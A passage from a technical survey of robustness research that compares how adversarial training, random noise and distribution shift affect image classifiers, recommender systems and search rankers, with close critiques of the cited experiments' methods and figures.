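*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, again found no general link between resistance to attack and robustness to other changes in the images. It scored 326 ImageNet networks under attack, on corrupted images and on images in unfamiliar styles, with each score taken as a share of the network's accuracy on clean images. Resistance to attack had no statistically significant rank correlation with either of the other two scores.

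The overall correlation between style and attack scores depends on how many networks of each kind are in the pool, and it can hide opposite effects. CLIP and similar models had a higher style score than standard networks (1.00 versus 0.56) but a lower attack score (0.10 versus 0.18). Adversarial training raised the attack score from 0.12 to 0.52 and the style score by only 0.03.

### More training data

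Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only method that helped on several of Taori and colleagues' natural shifts, and its gains on new photographs were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained partly on 300 million images from Google had 1.1. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had −0.2.

Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet to isolate the effect of the amount of data. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the trend. Cutting the number of classes had the same result. More of the same data apparently moves a network along the trend, so gains above the trend may come from more diverse data. However, these experiments cover only datasets smaller than ImageNet.

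*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks 55 networks in ARES-Bench. For eight architectures, it compares a network trained only on ImageNet with one of the same architecture first trained on a larger collection of 14 million images. Pre-training improved accuracy on ObjectNet for all eight, by 3 to 19 points. One transformer, Swin-S, gained 3.4 points on ObjectNet and 9.9 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures, but only 0.1 on clean images, so higher clean accuracy cannot account for those gains.

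Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, extend the range to 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks include colour changes, geometric masks and artistic renditions. None uses the network's gradients, so they are closer to common corruptions and natural shifts than to PGD. Of the images a network classified correctly before an attack, they measured the share it got wrong afterwards. This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so the first figure may include some of the effect of size.

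The choice of training images mattered too. DINOv2, which learned from a curated dataset, had the lowest failure rate at 10.3%. The SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images, had slightly higher failure rates.

### What adversarial training changes

Taori and colleagues found two natural shifts on which adversarially trained networks did better than the trend predicted. In the first, they scored each network on its worst frame from short runs of video frames that look alike to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. This test resembles an attack because it picks the worst of several small changes separately for each network, but every frame is real. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 and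 0.7 points on the two collections.

The second was ImageNet-R, where one adversarially trained network with built-in denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

ARES-Bench allows a more systematic check because it includes both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one for each of eleven architectures. Liu and colleagues trained the adversarial versions with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The table shows the average differences between the two networks in each pair.

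| Test set | What is different | Average change (points) | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | nothing | −6.8 | 0 of 11 |
| ImageNetV2 | newly collected photographs | −7.9 | 0 of 11 |
| ObjectNet | backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | −7.7 | 0 of 11 |
| ImageNet-V | unusual viewpoints | −6.6 | 0 of 11 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | −12.3 | 1 of 11 |
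| ImageNet-C | common corruptions | −9.5 | 1 of 11 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures | +7.0 | 10 of 11 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | artificially changed style | +4.7 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | +3.4 | 8 of 11 |

(The ImageNet-C row uses a score based on errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early network, so its points are not points of accuracy.)

Adversarial training helped when the style of the image changed but hurt on new photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that it makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Hesse and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that adversarial training raised the preference for shape from 0.29 to 0.72. A network that relies on shape is well suited to a sketch of a cat, which keeps the cat's outline but loses its fur, and less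 suited to a photograph from an odd angle, which changes the outline.

Lower clean accuracy does not explain all the losses. The adversarially trained ConvNext-L and the ordinary ResNet-152 have almost the same clean accuracy, 78.1% and 78.2%. ConvNext-L still scores lower on ObjectNet, 17.7% against 20.0%, even though it is the newer and larger architecture. On ImageNet-R, ConvNext-L scores higher, 59.4% against 40.5%, probably in part because its architecture is newer.

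Two vision transformers (ViTs) were the exceptions to the overall decline. Adversarial training raised their average scores across the benchmark's ten test sets from 34.0 to 35.2 and from 35.8 to 39.1. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the adversarial examples served as extra training data for an architecture that needs a lot of it. Ordinary pre-training on more images raised these averages much further, to 44.6 and 51.9.

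The gain on new styles was weaker in Hesse and colleagues' own eleven matched pairs. The style score rose from 0.60 to 0.63, which was not significant even at the 20% level. The score is a share of clean accuracy, which fell from 0.82 to 0.74, so accuracy on images in new styles probably fell slightly, from about 49% to 47%.

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 networks on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy under both attack and random perturbations. In most cases, it improved accuracy under random perturbations more than methods designed for them. Networks trained with those methods kept higher clean accuracy but were much less resistant to attack. The result for random perturbations fits the containment argument, since these perturbations come from a ball of limited size, but it does not extend to fog and reduced contrast.

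### Attacks on shifted data

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead measured $R_{\text{shift+adv}}$, the resistance to attack on shifted data. It evaluated 706 networks built to resist attacks on 23 data shifts: 15 common corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The attack was run afresh on the shifted images. Adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, 20 points on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget, and 27 points on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

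Despite these losses, adversarial accuracy before the shift predicted adversarial accuracy after it, with $R^2$ above 0.9 for most shifts. Li and colleagues stress that the most robust networks lose the most, and describe this as diminishing returns. These networks lose the most percentage points, but not the largest share of their adversarial accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 network fell 26 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%, and kept 63% of its adversarial accuracy. A much weaker one fell 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%, and kept 58%.

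The trend can fail badly for an individual method. Under Gaussian noise, a method called HAT lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy, compared with an average loss of 9, and it did almost as badly under two other kinds of noise. Li and colleagues do not explain why. The relationship was also weaker for fog and contrast, and the networks that did not follow it were mostly the better ones, which people would want to use.

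If the trends continued, a network with 100% adversarial accuracy on the original data would reach 66%, 71% and 43% on shifted data in the three settings. These ceilings are rough, since the best CIFAR-10 network in the $\ell_\infty$ setting reaches only 71% on the original data, but they suggest that improving accuracy on the original data will not be enough to make networks robust on shifted data.

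Li and colleagues also tested six types of attack that most of the networks had not been trained against, this time on the original images. Resistance carried over fairly well to attacks with larger budgets or other norms ($R^2$ above 0.7). But in the $\ell_\infty$ setting on CIFAR-10, it was almost unrelated to resistance to an attack that distorts the image spatially instead of changing pixel values within a norm limit.

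None of these figures measures accuracy on shifted data without an attack. Li and colleagues tested separately whether that accuracy correlates with adversarial accuracy on the original data. They found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet.

| Method | Original data, attacked | Original data, clean | Shifted data, no attack | Shifted data, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
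| FDA | 64.8% | 88.5% | 70.6% | 41.4% |
| DyART | 64.7% | 93.6% | 77.2% | 39.6% |
| MART | 56.7% | 87.5% | 70.2% | 35.5% |
| CARD-Deck | 1.0% | 96.5% | 83.5% | 0.5% |

FDA and DyART resist attacks equally well on the original data, but DyART is 6.6 points more accurate on the shifted data, as expected from its higher clean accuracy. FDA beats MART by 8 points under attack but by only 0.4 on shifted data without an attack. CARD-Deck, a leading method for handling common corruptions, is the most accurate of the four on shifted data but has almost no resistance to attack.

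### Why the correlations do not show a causal effect

*RobustBench* appears to contradict this. Among its CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher adversarial accuracy were also more accurate on corrupted images, on a re-collected test set and on images from another source. But it also notes that networks with higher adversarial accuracy often had higher clean accuracy, which could produce the same pattern. The link disappears in Li and colleagues' larger collection, where the trade-offs between clean and adversarial accuracy are more varied.

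ARES-Bench shows how misleading such a correlation can be. Eleven of its adversarially trained networks have an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture, and all eleven score lower on ObjectNet than their counterparts. Yet across those eleven, accuracy under a strong ensemble of attacks and accuracy on ObjectNet have a correlation of 0.98, which could be mistaken for evidence that making a network harder to attack improves its accuracy on new photographs.

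The correlation arises because the networks differ in much more than their resistance to attack. ConvNext and Swin are better architectures than ResNet-50, and they do better on both tests. Comparisons among adversarially trained networks therefore mostly reflect differences in architecture, size and training recipe, not the effect of adversarial training. The same is true of OODRobustBench's trends, so a correlation close to 1 can occur even when networks lose 27 points under shift and adversarial training has no advantage over ordinary training.

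The matched pairs in ARES-Bench come closer to isolating that effect, but Liu and colleagues took most of the ordinary networks from public releases, so other details of training may differ. A difference of a point or two in one pair could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall on ObjectNet in all eleven pairs.

The correlations are still useful for choosing among existing networks. Someone who expects attacks on new data can choose the network with the highest adversarial accuracy on the original data, while someone who expects new data without attacks should usually go by clean accuracy. Either way, the chosen network is worth testing on the expected shift, because the average trend would not have revealed HAT's collapse under noise.

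## Experiments on rankers that use numerical features and embeddings

There is less evidence on rankers than on image classifiers, and the experiments perturb different things. Some change the features of the items, as the definitions of $R_{\text{noise}}$ and $R_{\text{adv}}$ require. Others change values that the model has learned, which a seller or a faulty click counter cannot change.

### Noise and attacks on a recommender's embeddings

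He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, compared random noise with an attack of the same size on a recommender that uses matrix factorisation. The training data record only which users chose which items. From these records the model learns an embedding, here a vector of 64 numbers, for every user and every item. The score of item $i$ for user $u$ is the product of the two vectors:

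$$s_{ui} = p_u^\top q_i.$$

For a fixed user, this is a linear scorer with weights $p_u$ and features $q_i$, except that the model has learned both.

Training uses the same pairwise loss as RankNet, here called Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR). For each item $i$ that a user chose, the algorithm samples an item $j$ that the user did not choose and treats $i$ as better. The sum of the losses is $L(\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is the set of all embeddings. An additional penalty keeps the embeddings' norms from growing too large.

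The model's only inputs are identity numbers, and changing an identity number gives a different user or item, not a slightly altered one. He and colleagues therefore perturb the embeddings:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Gamma}{\|\Gamma\|_2},\qquad \Gamma=\nabla_\Delta L(\Theta+\Delta).$$

The attack is a version of FGSM for an $\ell_2$ budget. It moves each embedding a distance of $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, whereas FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. On data from Gowalla, an app on which people recorded the places they visited, random noise with $\varepsilon=0.4$ lowered NDCG by 1.6%, and the attack lowered it by 21.2%, about 13 times as much.

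The linear calculation predicts that an attack on a single embedding of 64 numbers moves the score $\sqrt{64}=8$ times as far as random noise of the same length. But each comparison uses three embeddings, the user's and those of both items, for a total of 192 numbers. If all three embeddings matter equally, the factor is $\sqrt{192}$, or about 14.

The closeness of 14 to 13 is partly luck. NDCG does not fall in proportion to the change in scores, and each item gets one perturbation for all its users, a compromise that is not the worst case for any of them. The ratio also depends on the budget, whereas the linear factor is the same at every $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, random noise cut NDCG by 10% and the attack cut it by 55%, a ratio of 5.5, according to the summary in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020). The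 experiment confirms that noise badly understates the damage an attack can do, but it cannot confirm the square-root law.

He et al. also measured the share of training pairs that the model ordered correctly. At $\varepsilon=1$ the attack lowered this share by only 5.1%, while NDCG on the test data fell by 55.4%. Gowalla has 52,400 places, so if 5% of them wrongly move above the place that a user visited next, that place drops by about 2,600 positions, far outside the top 100 that this version of NDCG covers.

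These experiments don't measure $R_{\text{adv}}$ for item features, because nobody outside the company can edit an embedding. Anelli and colleagues say they aim to find models that a small parameter change would break, such as when a company updates its model after new users or products arrive. Such an update is neither random nor the worst possible, so its effect could lie anywhere between the two measurements.

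### Adversarial Personalized Ranking

He and colleagues then used the attack for training, in a method that they call Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). It starts from a model that has already had 1,000 passes through the data with the ordinary loss. At each further step, the algorithm draws a user, a chosen item and an unchosen one, computes $\Delta_{\text{adv}}$ for the three embeddings, holds it fixed, and takes a gradient step on

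$$L(\Theta)+\lambda\,L(\Theta+\Delta_{\text{adv}}).$$

APR keeps the ordinary loss and adds an adversarial loss with weight $\lambda$, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained their image networks only on perturbed examples. APR's main results use $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Dataset | NDCG, ordinary training | NDCG, APR | Loss under attack, ordinary training | Loss under attack, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
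| Yelp (businesses) | 0.042 | 0.047 | 22.1% | 4.7% |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.089 | 0.094 | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Gowalla (places) | 0.188 | 0.221 | 26.3% | 2.9% |

APR improved NDCG even without an attack, whereas adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean data. The average gain over ordinary training was 11.2% across the three datasets, two list lengths and two quality measures. Extra training time does not explain the gain, because continuing with the ordinary loss for just as long brought little improvement.

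This gain is on ordinary test data, so it is evidence about undisturbed NDCG, not $R_{\text{shift}}$. For each user, He and colleagues held out one choice from the same dataset and checked how high the model ranked it. On Yelp and Gowalla they held out the latest choice, so the test data are slightly newer than the training data. But they had no test set from the training period for comparison, so the gain may have nothing to do with the passage of time.

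The apparent robustness also depends on the length (norm) of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding multiplies all score gaps by four and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it only doubles the effect of a small perturbation of fixed length. The model then looks about twice as robust without having learned anything. He et al. found that APR did lengthen the embeddings. They correctly point out that scaling alone could not have improved the ranking, but it may still account for part of the difference between the last two columns of the table. A perturbation budget that grows with the length of the embeddings would remove this effect.

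### Multi-step attacks on APR

APR trains models against a single-step attack, which may miss more damaging perturbations nearby. Anelli and colleagues attacked ordinary and APR-trained models with PGD and a similar attack, using data from the music service Last.fm and the film-rating site MovieLens. The table gives NDCG for the top ten recommendations at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The PGD column averages results over attacks with different numbers of steps.

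| Data and training | No attack | Single step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, ordinary | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| Last.fm, APR | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| MovieLens, ordinary | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| MovieLens, APR | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.023 |

On Last.fm, the APR model's NDCG fell by 11% under the single-step attack and by 57% under PGD. The ordinary model did far worse, and after about 25 steps its recommendations were no better than random.

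The two attacks do not have the same budget, though. The single-step attack moves an embedding by a length of $\varepsilon$. The multi-step attacks take steps of length $\varepsilon/4$ and stop only when an individual number has moved by $\varepsilon$, so 25 steps can move an embedding by up to $6.25\varepsilon$. Anelli and colleagues conclude that multi-step attacks need only a fifth of the budget, because they do as much harm at $\varepsilon\approx0.1$ as the single step does at 0.5. But 25 steps at $\varepsilon=0.1$ can move an embedding by 0.625, more than the single step's 0.5. The difference in how the budget is measured could therefore explain the whole advantage. The experiment does establish that APR's protection weakens against changes several times longer than those in its training, and that some of it remains.

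The amount of data per user and item also affects robustness. When Anelli and colleagues removed users and items with few interactions from the MovieLens data, the share of user–item pairs with a recorded interaction rose from 5% to 14%, and the loss that PGD caused in the ordinary model fell from 44% to 29%.

### Popularity and the gain in accuracy

One drawback of APR is that it recommends popular items more often. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) compared APR with ordinary training on a set of Amazon ratings. APR raised NDCG by 4.6%, but it also raised the average popularity of the recommended items by 23%. The share of items that appeared in anyone's top 50 fell from 99% to 91%, and the share of recommendations that came from the less popular four-fifths of the catalogue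 fell from 35% to 28%. On a small MovieLens dataset, NDCG rose by 3.2% and popularity by only 0.4%.

This happens because the algorithm draws the chosen item in each pair from the recorded interactions, so it is often a popular one, and draws the unchosen item uniformly from the whole catalogue. On average, the updates therefore raise the scores of popular items and lower those of the others. In ordinary training this effect soon stops, because the model orders most pairs by a wide margin and the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. The perturbation in APR narrows the margins again, so the effect continues.

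The same process may explain some of APR's gain in accuracy, since popular items are also overrepresented among the held-out choices. If so, the gain could shrink or reverse in a country or season where other items are popular. Popularity would then be a spurious feature, much as backgrounds are for Moayeri and colleagues' image classifiers. Anelli and colleagues did not test this, and they measured popularity on data from the same source as the training set.

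*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation of the gain. The paper analyses a recommender with a single item, which each user either likes ($r=1$) or dislikes ($r=-1$). The user embeddings are Gaussian around $r\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is a fixed vector, and the model predicts a user's opinion from the sign of $u^\top v$, where $v$ is the item's embedding. The loss is $-\sum r\,u^\top v$. The paper proves that after some ordinary training, one more round with the adversarial loss leaves a lower error than one more ordinary round. The proof requires that $\varepsilon$ stay below a limit and that $\bar u$ be long compared with the spread of the user embeddings.

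The theorem compares the two methods after the same number of rounds, which favours the adversarial one. The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times a perturbed copy of it. When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the copy is nearly identical to the original, so each update is about $1+\lambda$ times as large. With $\lambda=1$, doubling the learning rate in ordinary training would do as well. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial training makes faster progress, but not that it produces a better final model. The gain that He and colleagues found appeared after ordinary training had stalled, so faster progress is unlikely to explain it.

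Zhang and colleagues also tested APR against attacks that outsiders can carry out. The attacker registers fake users, whose invented choices enter the training data and promote a target item. Success is measured as the share of genuine users who then see the target in their top 50. On Gowalla, APR cut this share from 0.20% to 0.03% under one attack, but the average rose under three others, from 0.15% to 0.20%, from 0.12% to 0.18% and from 0.25% to 0.26%. The results varied so much between runs that these increases may be chance. APR lowered the attacker's success in all four cases on a Yelp dataset and in two out of three on a news dataset. Resistance to changes in the embeddings evidently protects against fake users only in some cases.

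The gain in ordinary accuracy was just as uneven. APR raised NDCG@20 by 49% on Gowalla, by 8% on Yelp and not at all on the news data. Zhang and colleagues then allowed larger perturbations for users with longer embeddings. This version had a lower average attack success than APR in all eleven combinations of dataset and attack, and higher accuracy on all three clean datasets. These results support measuring $\varepsilon$ relative to the length of the embedding.

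### Recommenders and search engines that use images

A recommender that looks at product photographs has an input that one can perturb. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, add image features to matrix factorisation:

$$s_{ui}=p_u^\top(q_i+E\,c_i).$$

The vector $c_i$ holds the features that a ResNet-50 network extracts from the picture, and the matrix $E$ converts them to a vector of the same length as an embedding. Tang and colleagues perturb $c_i$ instead of the pixels because rerunning the image network at every training step would be too slow. A seller controls only the pixels, so a budget on $c_i$ may allow changes that no real picture produces.

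Random changes to the image features lowered NDCG slightly, and adversarial changes lowered it severely. The score is linear in the image features $c_i$, so the linear calculation applies directly. ResNet-50 normally produces 2,048 features per image, and with that many, an adversarial change to one image's features moves the score about 45 times as far as random noise of the same length.

With a budget of 0.1, the attack cut NDCG by 30.4% on Amazon's women's products and by 11.9% on Pinterest. Adversarial training reduced these losses to 5.3% and 6.2%. It also raised NDCG when there was no attack, by 5% on Amazon and 6% on Pinterest.

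Tang and colleagues report one result under conditions that resemble a natural distribution shift. About half of the items in their test sets never appear in training, so the model has to rank those items by their pictures alone. On Pinterest, adversarial training improved NDCG by 101% on these new items and by 2.2% on familiar ones. The larger gain on new items makes sense because the training perturbs the part of the input that the model relies on to rank them.

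But the doubling starts from a very low score. If new items also make up about half of the test cases, the published averages imply that their NDCG rose from about 0.009 to 0.018. A random order would score 0.0045, and familiar items scored about 0.23. The shift is also mild, because the new items come from the same site and users as the training data.

It is also unclear whether the gain requires worst-case changes. Tang and colleagues state that training with random noise would be less effective, but they cite only evidence that such noise does little harm to a model that is already trained. Random noise during training might also lead $E$ to ignore unreliable features, and finding out would require training a model that way. Even so, this experiment comes closest of those in this section to covering noise, attack and new data with the same recommender, though it lacks a noise test of the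 adversarially trained version.

*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, by Zhou, Niu and colleagues, studies image search in which a network turns the query picture and every candidate into embeddings and ranks the candidates by distance from the query. The attack uses PGD to change pixels within an $\ell_\infty$ budget and push one candidate up or down the ranking. On handwritten digits, it raised a typical candidate from the middle of the list to the top 13% for one query with a budget of 0.1, and to the top 2% with a budget of 0.3.

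Promoting a picture for many queries at once is harder than for one. For ten random queries, an attack with the larger budget raised the candidate only to the top 18%. Demotion hardly gets harder with more queries. A candidate in the top 2% fell to about 94% of the way down the list for one query and 93% for ten. Promotion is harder because the picture has to come close to every query rather than just move away from them. The demotion test was also easier because all ten queries resembled the candidate from the start.

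When Zhou and colleagues tried Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on the ranker, the loss diverged, so they instead trained against the perturbation that moves each embedding furthest from its original position. With this defence, attacks with a budget of 0.1 raised a typical candidate only to the top 42%, and the share of queries with a correct first result fell from 99.1% to 98.3%.

### A Wasserstein ranker against boosted trees

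Sotudian and colleagues tested a ranker that uses numerical features like those in web search. Their model, DRMRR, multiplies a document's features by a matrix to predict several scores, each measuring how well the document suits a particular position. It puts the document with the highest first score on top, then uses the second score to fill the second position, and so on. Training against a Wasserstein ball adds a penalty on the size of the matrix, like the penalty on the weights of a linear scorer.

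The robustness tests use OHSUMED, a collection of medical articles with 106 queries, 45 features per document and relevance grades from 0 to 2. They compare DRMRR with three rankers built from boosted decision trees: two versions of LambdaMART, and XE-MART, which its author proposed as a more robust alternative. On clean data, DRMRR had an NDCG of 0.478 for the top five results, and the best tree model had 0.462. Sotudian and colleagues then perturbed the test documents in three ways and the training labels in one.

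The noise test added Gaussian noise to the documents of 75% of the test queries. DRMRR's performance stayed nearly constant and above that of the trees, which fell moderately. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and the experiment varied its mean, so apart from a tiny random part, the test adds the same amount to every document's features. This is more like the error of a miscalibrated instrument than random noise. It shifts each of DRMRR's predicted numbers equally for all the documents of a query, so it cannot change their order. The same is true of any linear ranker, with or without robust training. Decision trees compare features with fixed thresholds, so the same shift can send two documents down different branches and change their order.

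The second test is a transferred attack. Sotudian and colleagues trained a separate linear regression on the same data, computed FGSM perturbations against it, and gave the same perturbed documents to all four rankers. The perturbations raise the regression's scores for documents it already scores too high and lower its scores for those it scores too low. DRMRR was again the least sensitive. This is better evidence than the noise test because an attack on one linear model should, if anything, transfer more easily to another linear model, such as DRMRR, than to trees.

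For the third test, they trained a small neural network to imitate each ranker's outputs and computed the FGSM perturbations against the imitation, so each ranker faced an attack aimed at it. The tree models had looked adequate under noise, but their performance fell sharply under this attack, while DRMRR's fell much less. Most of the difference between the rankers did not appear in the noise test.

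The contrast does not show how far random noise understates an attack of equal size, because the noise was mostly a constant shift. It also does not give $R_{\text{adv}}$ for any of the models. The strength of an attack through an imitation depends on how closely the imitation matches the model. If the network copied the trees better than it copied DRMRR, the trees would look more fragile than they are. DRMRR's weights are known and its predicted numbers are linear in the features, so an attack that uses the weights directly would be a stricter test.

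In the fourth test, the training labels contained errors and the test data were clean. Each label had an 85% chance of being correct in the "low" noise setting and a 70% chance in the "high" one. Sotudian and colleagues argue that the trees degrade more as the labels get worse, citing DRMRR's lead in NDCG, which grew from 1.59 to 1.68 percentage points. However, all four models scored higher on all four measures with more label noise.

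| NDCG for the top five (%) | Clean labels | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMRR | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| LambdaMART, trained for average precision | 45.2 | 45.9 | 47.2 |
| LambdaMART, trained for NDCG | 46.2 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| XE-MART | 44.3 | 46.2 | 46.2 |

The trees do better with either level of noise than with clean labels, so swapped column headings would not explain the result. More likely, the dataset is too small to measure effects of a point or two. Sotudian and colleagues split the queries into five groups of about 21 and tested on one group at a time. DRMRR leads by 1.6 points on clean data, but the standard deviation of its NDCG across groups is 6.6 points. Some of that spread comes from groups with harder queries, which affect every model, so the lead could still be consistent across groups. Checking this would require comparing the models group by group.

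The comparison with trees also does not show whether the Wasserstein penalty is what helps. Unlike the trees, DRMRR is linear and predicts several numbers per document, and its resistance to a constant shift comes from linearity alone. The natural baseline is the same model with a radius of zero, which removes the penalty. Every test uses a single collection of articles, so the results do not measure $R_{\text{shift}}$.

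### Regularisation and edited documents

Ordinary rankers are trained with a penalty on the weights to avoid overfitting. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, asked whether this penalty also makes rankings more stable. A change of given length in a document's feature vector can move a linear score by at most an amount proportional to $\|w\|_2$, the length of the weight vector, and a stronger penalty reduces that length. They conclude that, other things being equal, stronger regularisation makes the ranking less likely to change.

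The condition "other things being equal" matters because halving the weights also halves every score gap, which leaves the ranking as fragile as before. RankSVM, the linear ranker in their experiments, avoids this problem for some pairs of documents. Its training loss penalises any pair whose score gap is below 1. If the gap is at least 1, the lower document has to move by at least $1/\|w\|_2$ to overtake the upper one, so reducing the norm of the weights from 2 to 1 doubles this minimum distance from 0.5 to 1. But a stronger penalty on the weights also leaves more pairs with gaps below 1, and the minimum doesn't apply to them.

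Goren and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear rankers, conjecturing that the less a learned ranking function varies with its training sample, the more robust its rankings are. They tested this on documents from an earlier competition, in which 52 students wrote short texts for 31 commercial queries and revised them over eight rounds to earn extra course credit for a high rank. After each round the students saw the ranking and their rivals' texts, but they did not know the ranking function.

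Goren and colleagues used their own models, with 26 text features, to rank the texts for each query in every round, and measured how much the order changed between consecutive rounds. Stronger regularisation, which for LambdaMART means fewer and smaller trees, made the rankings of both RankSVM and LambdaMART more stable. RankSVM was more stable than LambdaMART, as the conjecture predicts.

These edits are more realistic than a gradient step, since each produces a text that someone could publish. They lie between random noise and a worst-case attack, because the students were trying to rank higher but could only guess which changes would help. The ranker they were writing for was a version of LambdaMART. Edits that worked on it probably transfer better to another LambdaMART model than to RankSVM, which could explain part of RankSVM's advantage without any difference in variance.

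A ranker can be stable without ranking well. For example, one that ignored the text altogether would be perfectly stable but useless. The proportion of relevant documents fell over the course of the competition, so some documents should have moved down, and a ranker that correctly demoted them would count as less robust by these measures. Calculating NDCG in each round from fresh relevance grades would distinguish the ranking changes that helped users from those that harmed them.

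## Experiments on models that rank text

The smallest possible edit to a text changes one character, and many models then process the edited word as an entirely different one. Researchers therefore test text rankers with typing errors or random word changes instead of numerical noise. In the adversarial test, an algorithm searches for the words that change the ranking most, and the perturbation budget limits how many words it may add or replace. To test natural shift, researchers use new types of query or a different document collection.

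Unlike Gaussian noise spread over hundreds of features, random edits to a query can do serious harm because a query has so few words. Suppose one of a query's six words decides the ranking. A typo in a random word hits the decisive one a sixth of the time, so an adversary who chooses the word does only six times as much damage on average. Documents are longer, so most random edits to them change nothing important.

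### Random typos and new collections

Wu and colleagues tested eleven rankers on edited queries and new collections. QL and BM25 are classical formulas that score a document by how often the query's words occur in it. Prank, RankSVM and LambdaMART are trained to combine numerical features, such as BM25 scores for a page's title and body. DSSM, DRMM, Conv-KNRM and Duet are neural networks that compare the text of the query and the document directly. BERT and ColBERT are also neural networks, but they start from a language model already trained on a large amount of general text.

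The test data come from MS MARCO, a collection of web documents with 5,193 test queries. Each query has one relevant document. The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over queries of one divided by the relevant document's position. A model that always ranked the relevant document second would score 0.5.

For the noise test, Wu and colleagues picked a random word in each query and added, removed, replaced or swapped letters inside it. In another version, they added, removed or replaced a random word. They call these edits attacks, but the edits don't depend on the model, so the results measure $R_{\text{noise}}$. Each model re-ranked 100 documents that QL had already retrieved for the query. The test therefore leaves out cases where a typo keeps the search engine from retrieving the relevant document at all.

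In the shift test, each model was trained on either MQ2007, which has queries about government web pages, or Robust04, which has 250 queries about news articles, and then tested on MS MARCO. The drop in performance is relative to the same kind of model trained on MS MARCO.

| Model | MRR, unedited queries | One typo | One random word change | Trained on MQ2007 | Trained on Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
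| DSSM | 0.122 | −1% | −1% | −72% | +11% |
| Duet | 0.139 | −6% | −5% | −81% | −76% |
| Conv-KNRM | 0.172 | −11% | −11% | −84% | −72% |
| LambdaMART | 0.271 | −13% | −8% | −19% | −15% |
| Prank | 0.231 | −20% | −15% | −33% | −13% |
| RankSVM | 0.254 | −21% | −14% | −15% | −3% |
| BM25 | 0.261 | −23% | −24% | −2% | −22% |
| ColBERT | 0.336 | −26% | −34% | −67% | −64% |
| BERT | 0.280 | −28% | −31% | −61% | −40% |
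| QL | 0.222 | −31% | −36% | 0% | −3% |
| DRMM | 0.134 | −34% | −33% | −47% | +50% |

(For ColBERT with one typo, Wu and colleagues give a drop of 26%, but their MRR figures imply 22%. The choice makes little difference to what follows.)

BERT and ColBERT lost about a quarter of their MRR with one typo and half with two typos, possibly because they break an unfamiliar word into several pieces, so one misspelt word becomes several wrong inputs. QL and DRMM, which treat a misspelt word as an unknown word, lost even more with the first typo.

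DSSM's results hardly changed. It breaks words into short sequences of letters, and a typo leaves most of these intact. This explains why misspellings have little effect, but not why changing a whole word lowers its performance by only 1%. The queries average about six words, so a ranker whose results barely change after such an edit is probably making little use of the query. DSSM also had the lowest MRR of the eleven models on unedited queries. ColBERT, though fragile, still gave the best results after one typo. After two, LambdaMART led with 0.210, and ColBERT had fallen to 0.164.

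Different models did best on the new collections. QL and BM25 have only one or two parameters to tune, so little in them can fail elsewhere, although BM25 lost 22% with the settings that suited news articles. Most of the neural models lost far more. After training on MQ2007, Duet and Conv-KNRM had MRRs of 0.027 and 0.028 on MS MARCO, which is worse than a random order. (ColBERT puts the relevant document in its top ten for 62% of queries, so at least 62% of the candidate lists contain it, and shuffling the lists would give an MRR of at least 0.032.) The two models must have learned signals that ranked relevant documents lower on web data, as spurious features can.

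DRMM gained 50% under the shift because it learned so little from MS MARCO that training on about 200 news queries gave better results. A drop rate measured this way can look good because the baseline is bad, so the gain does not show that the shift helped DRMM.

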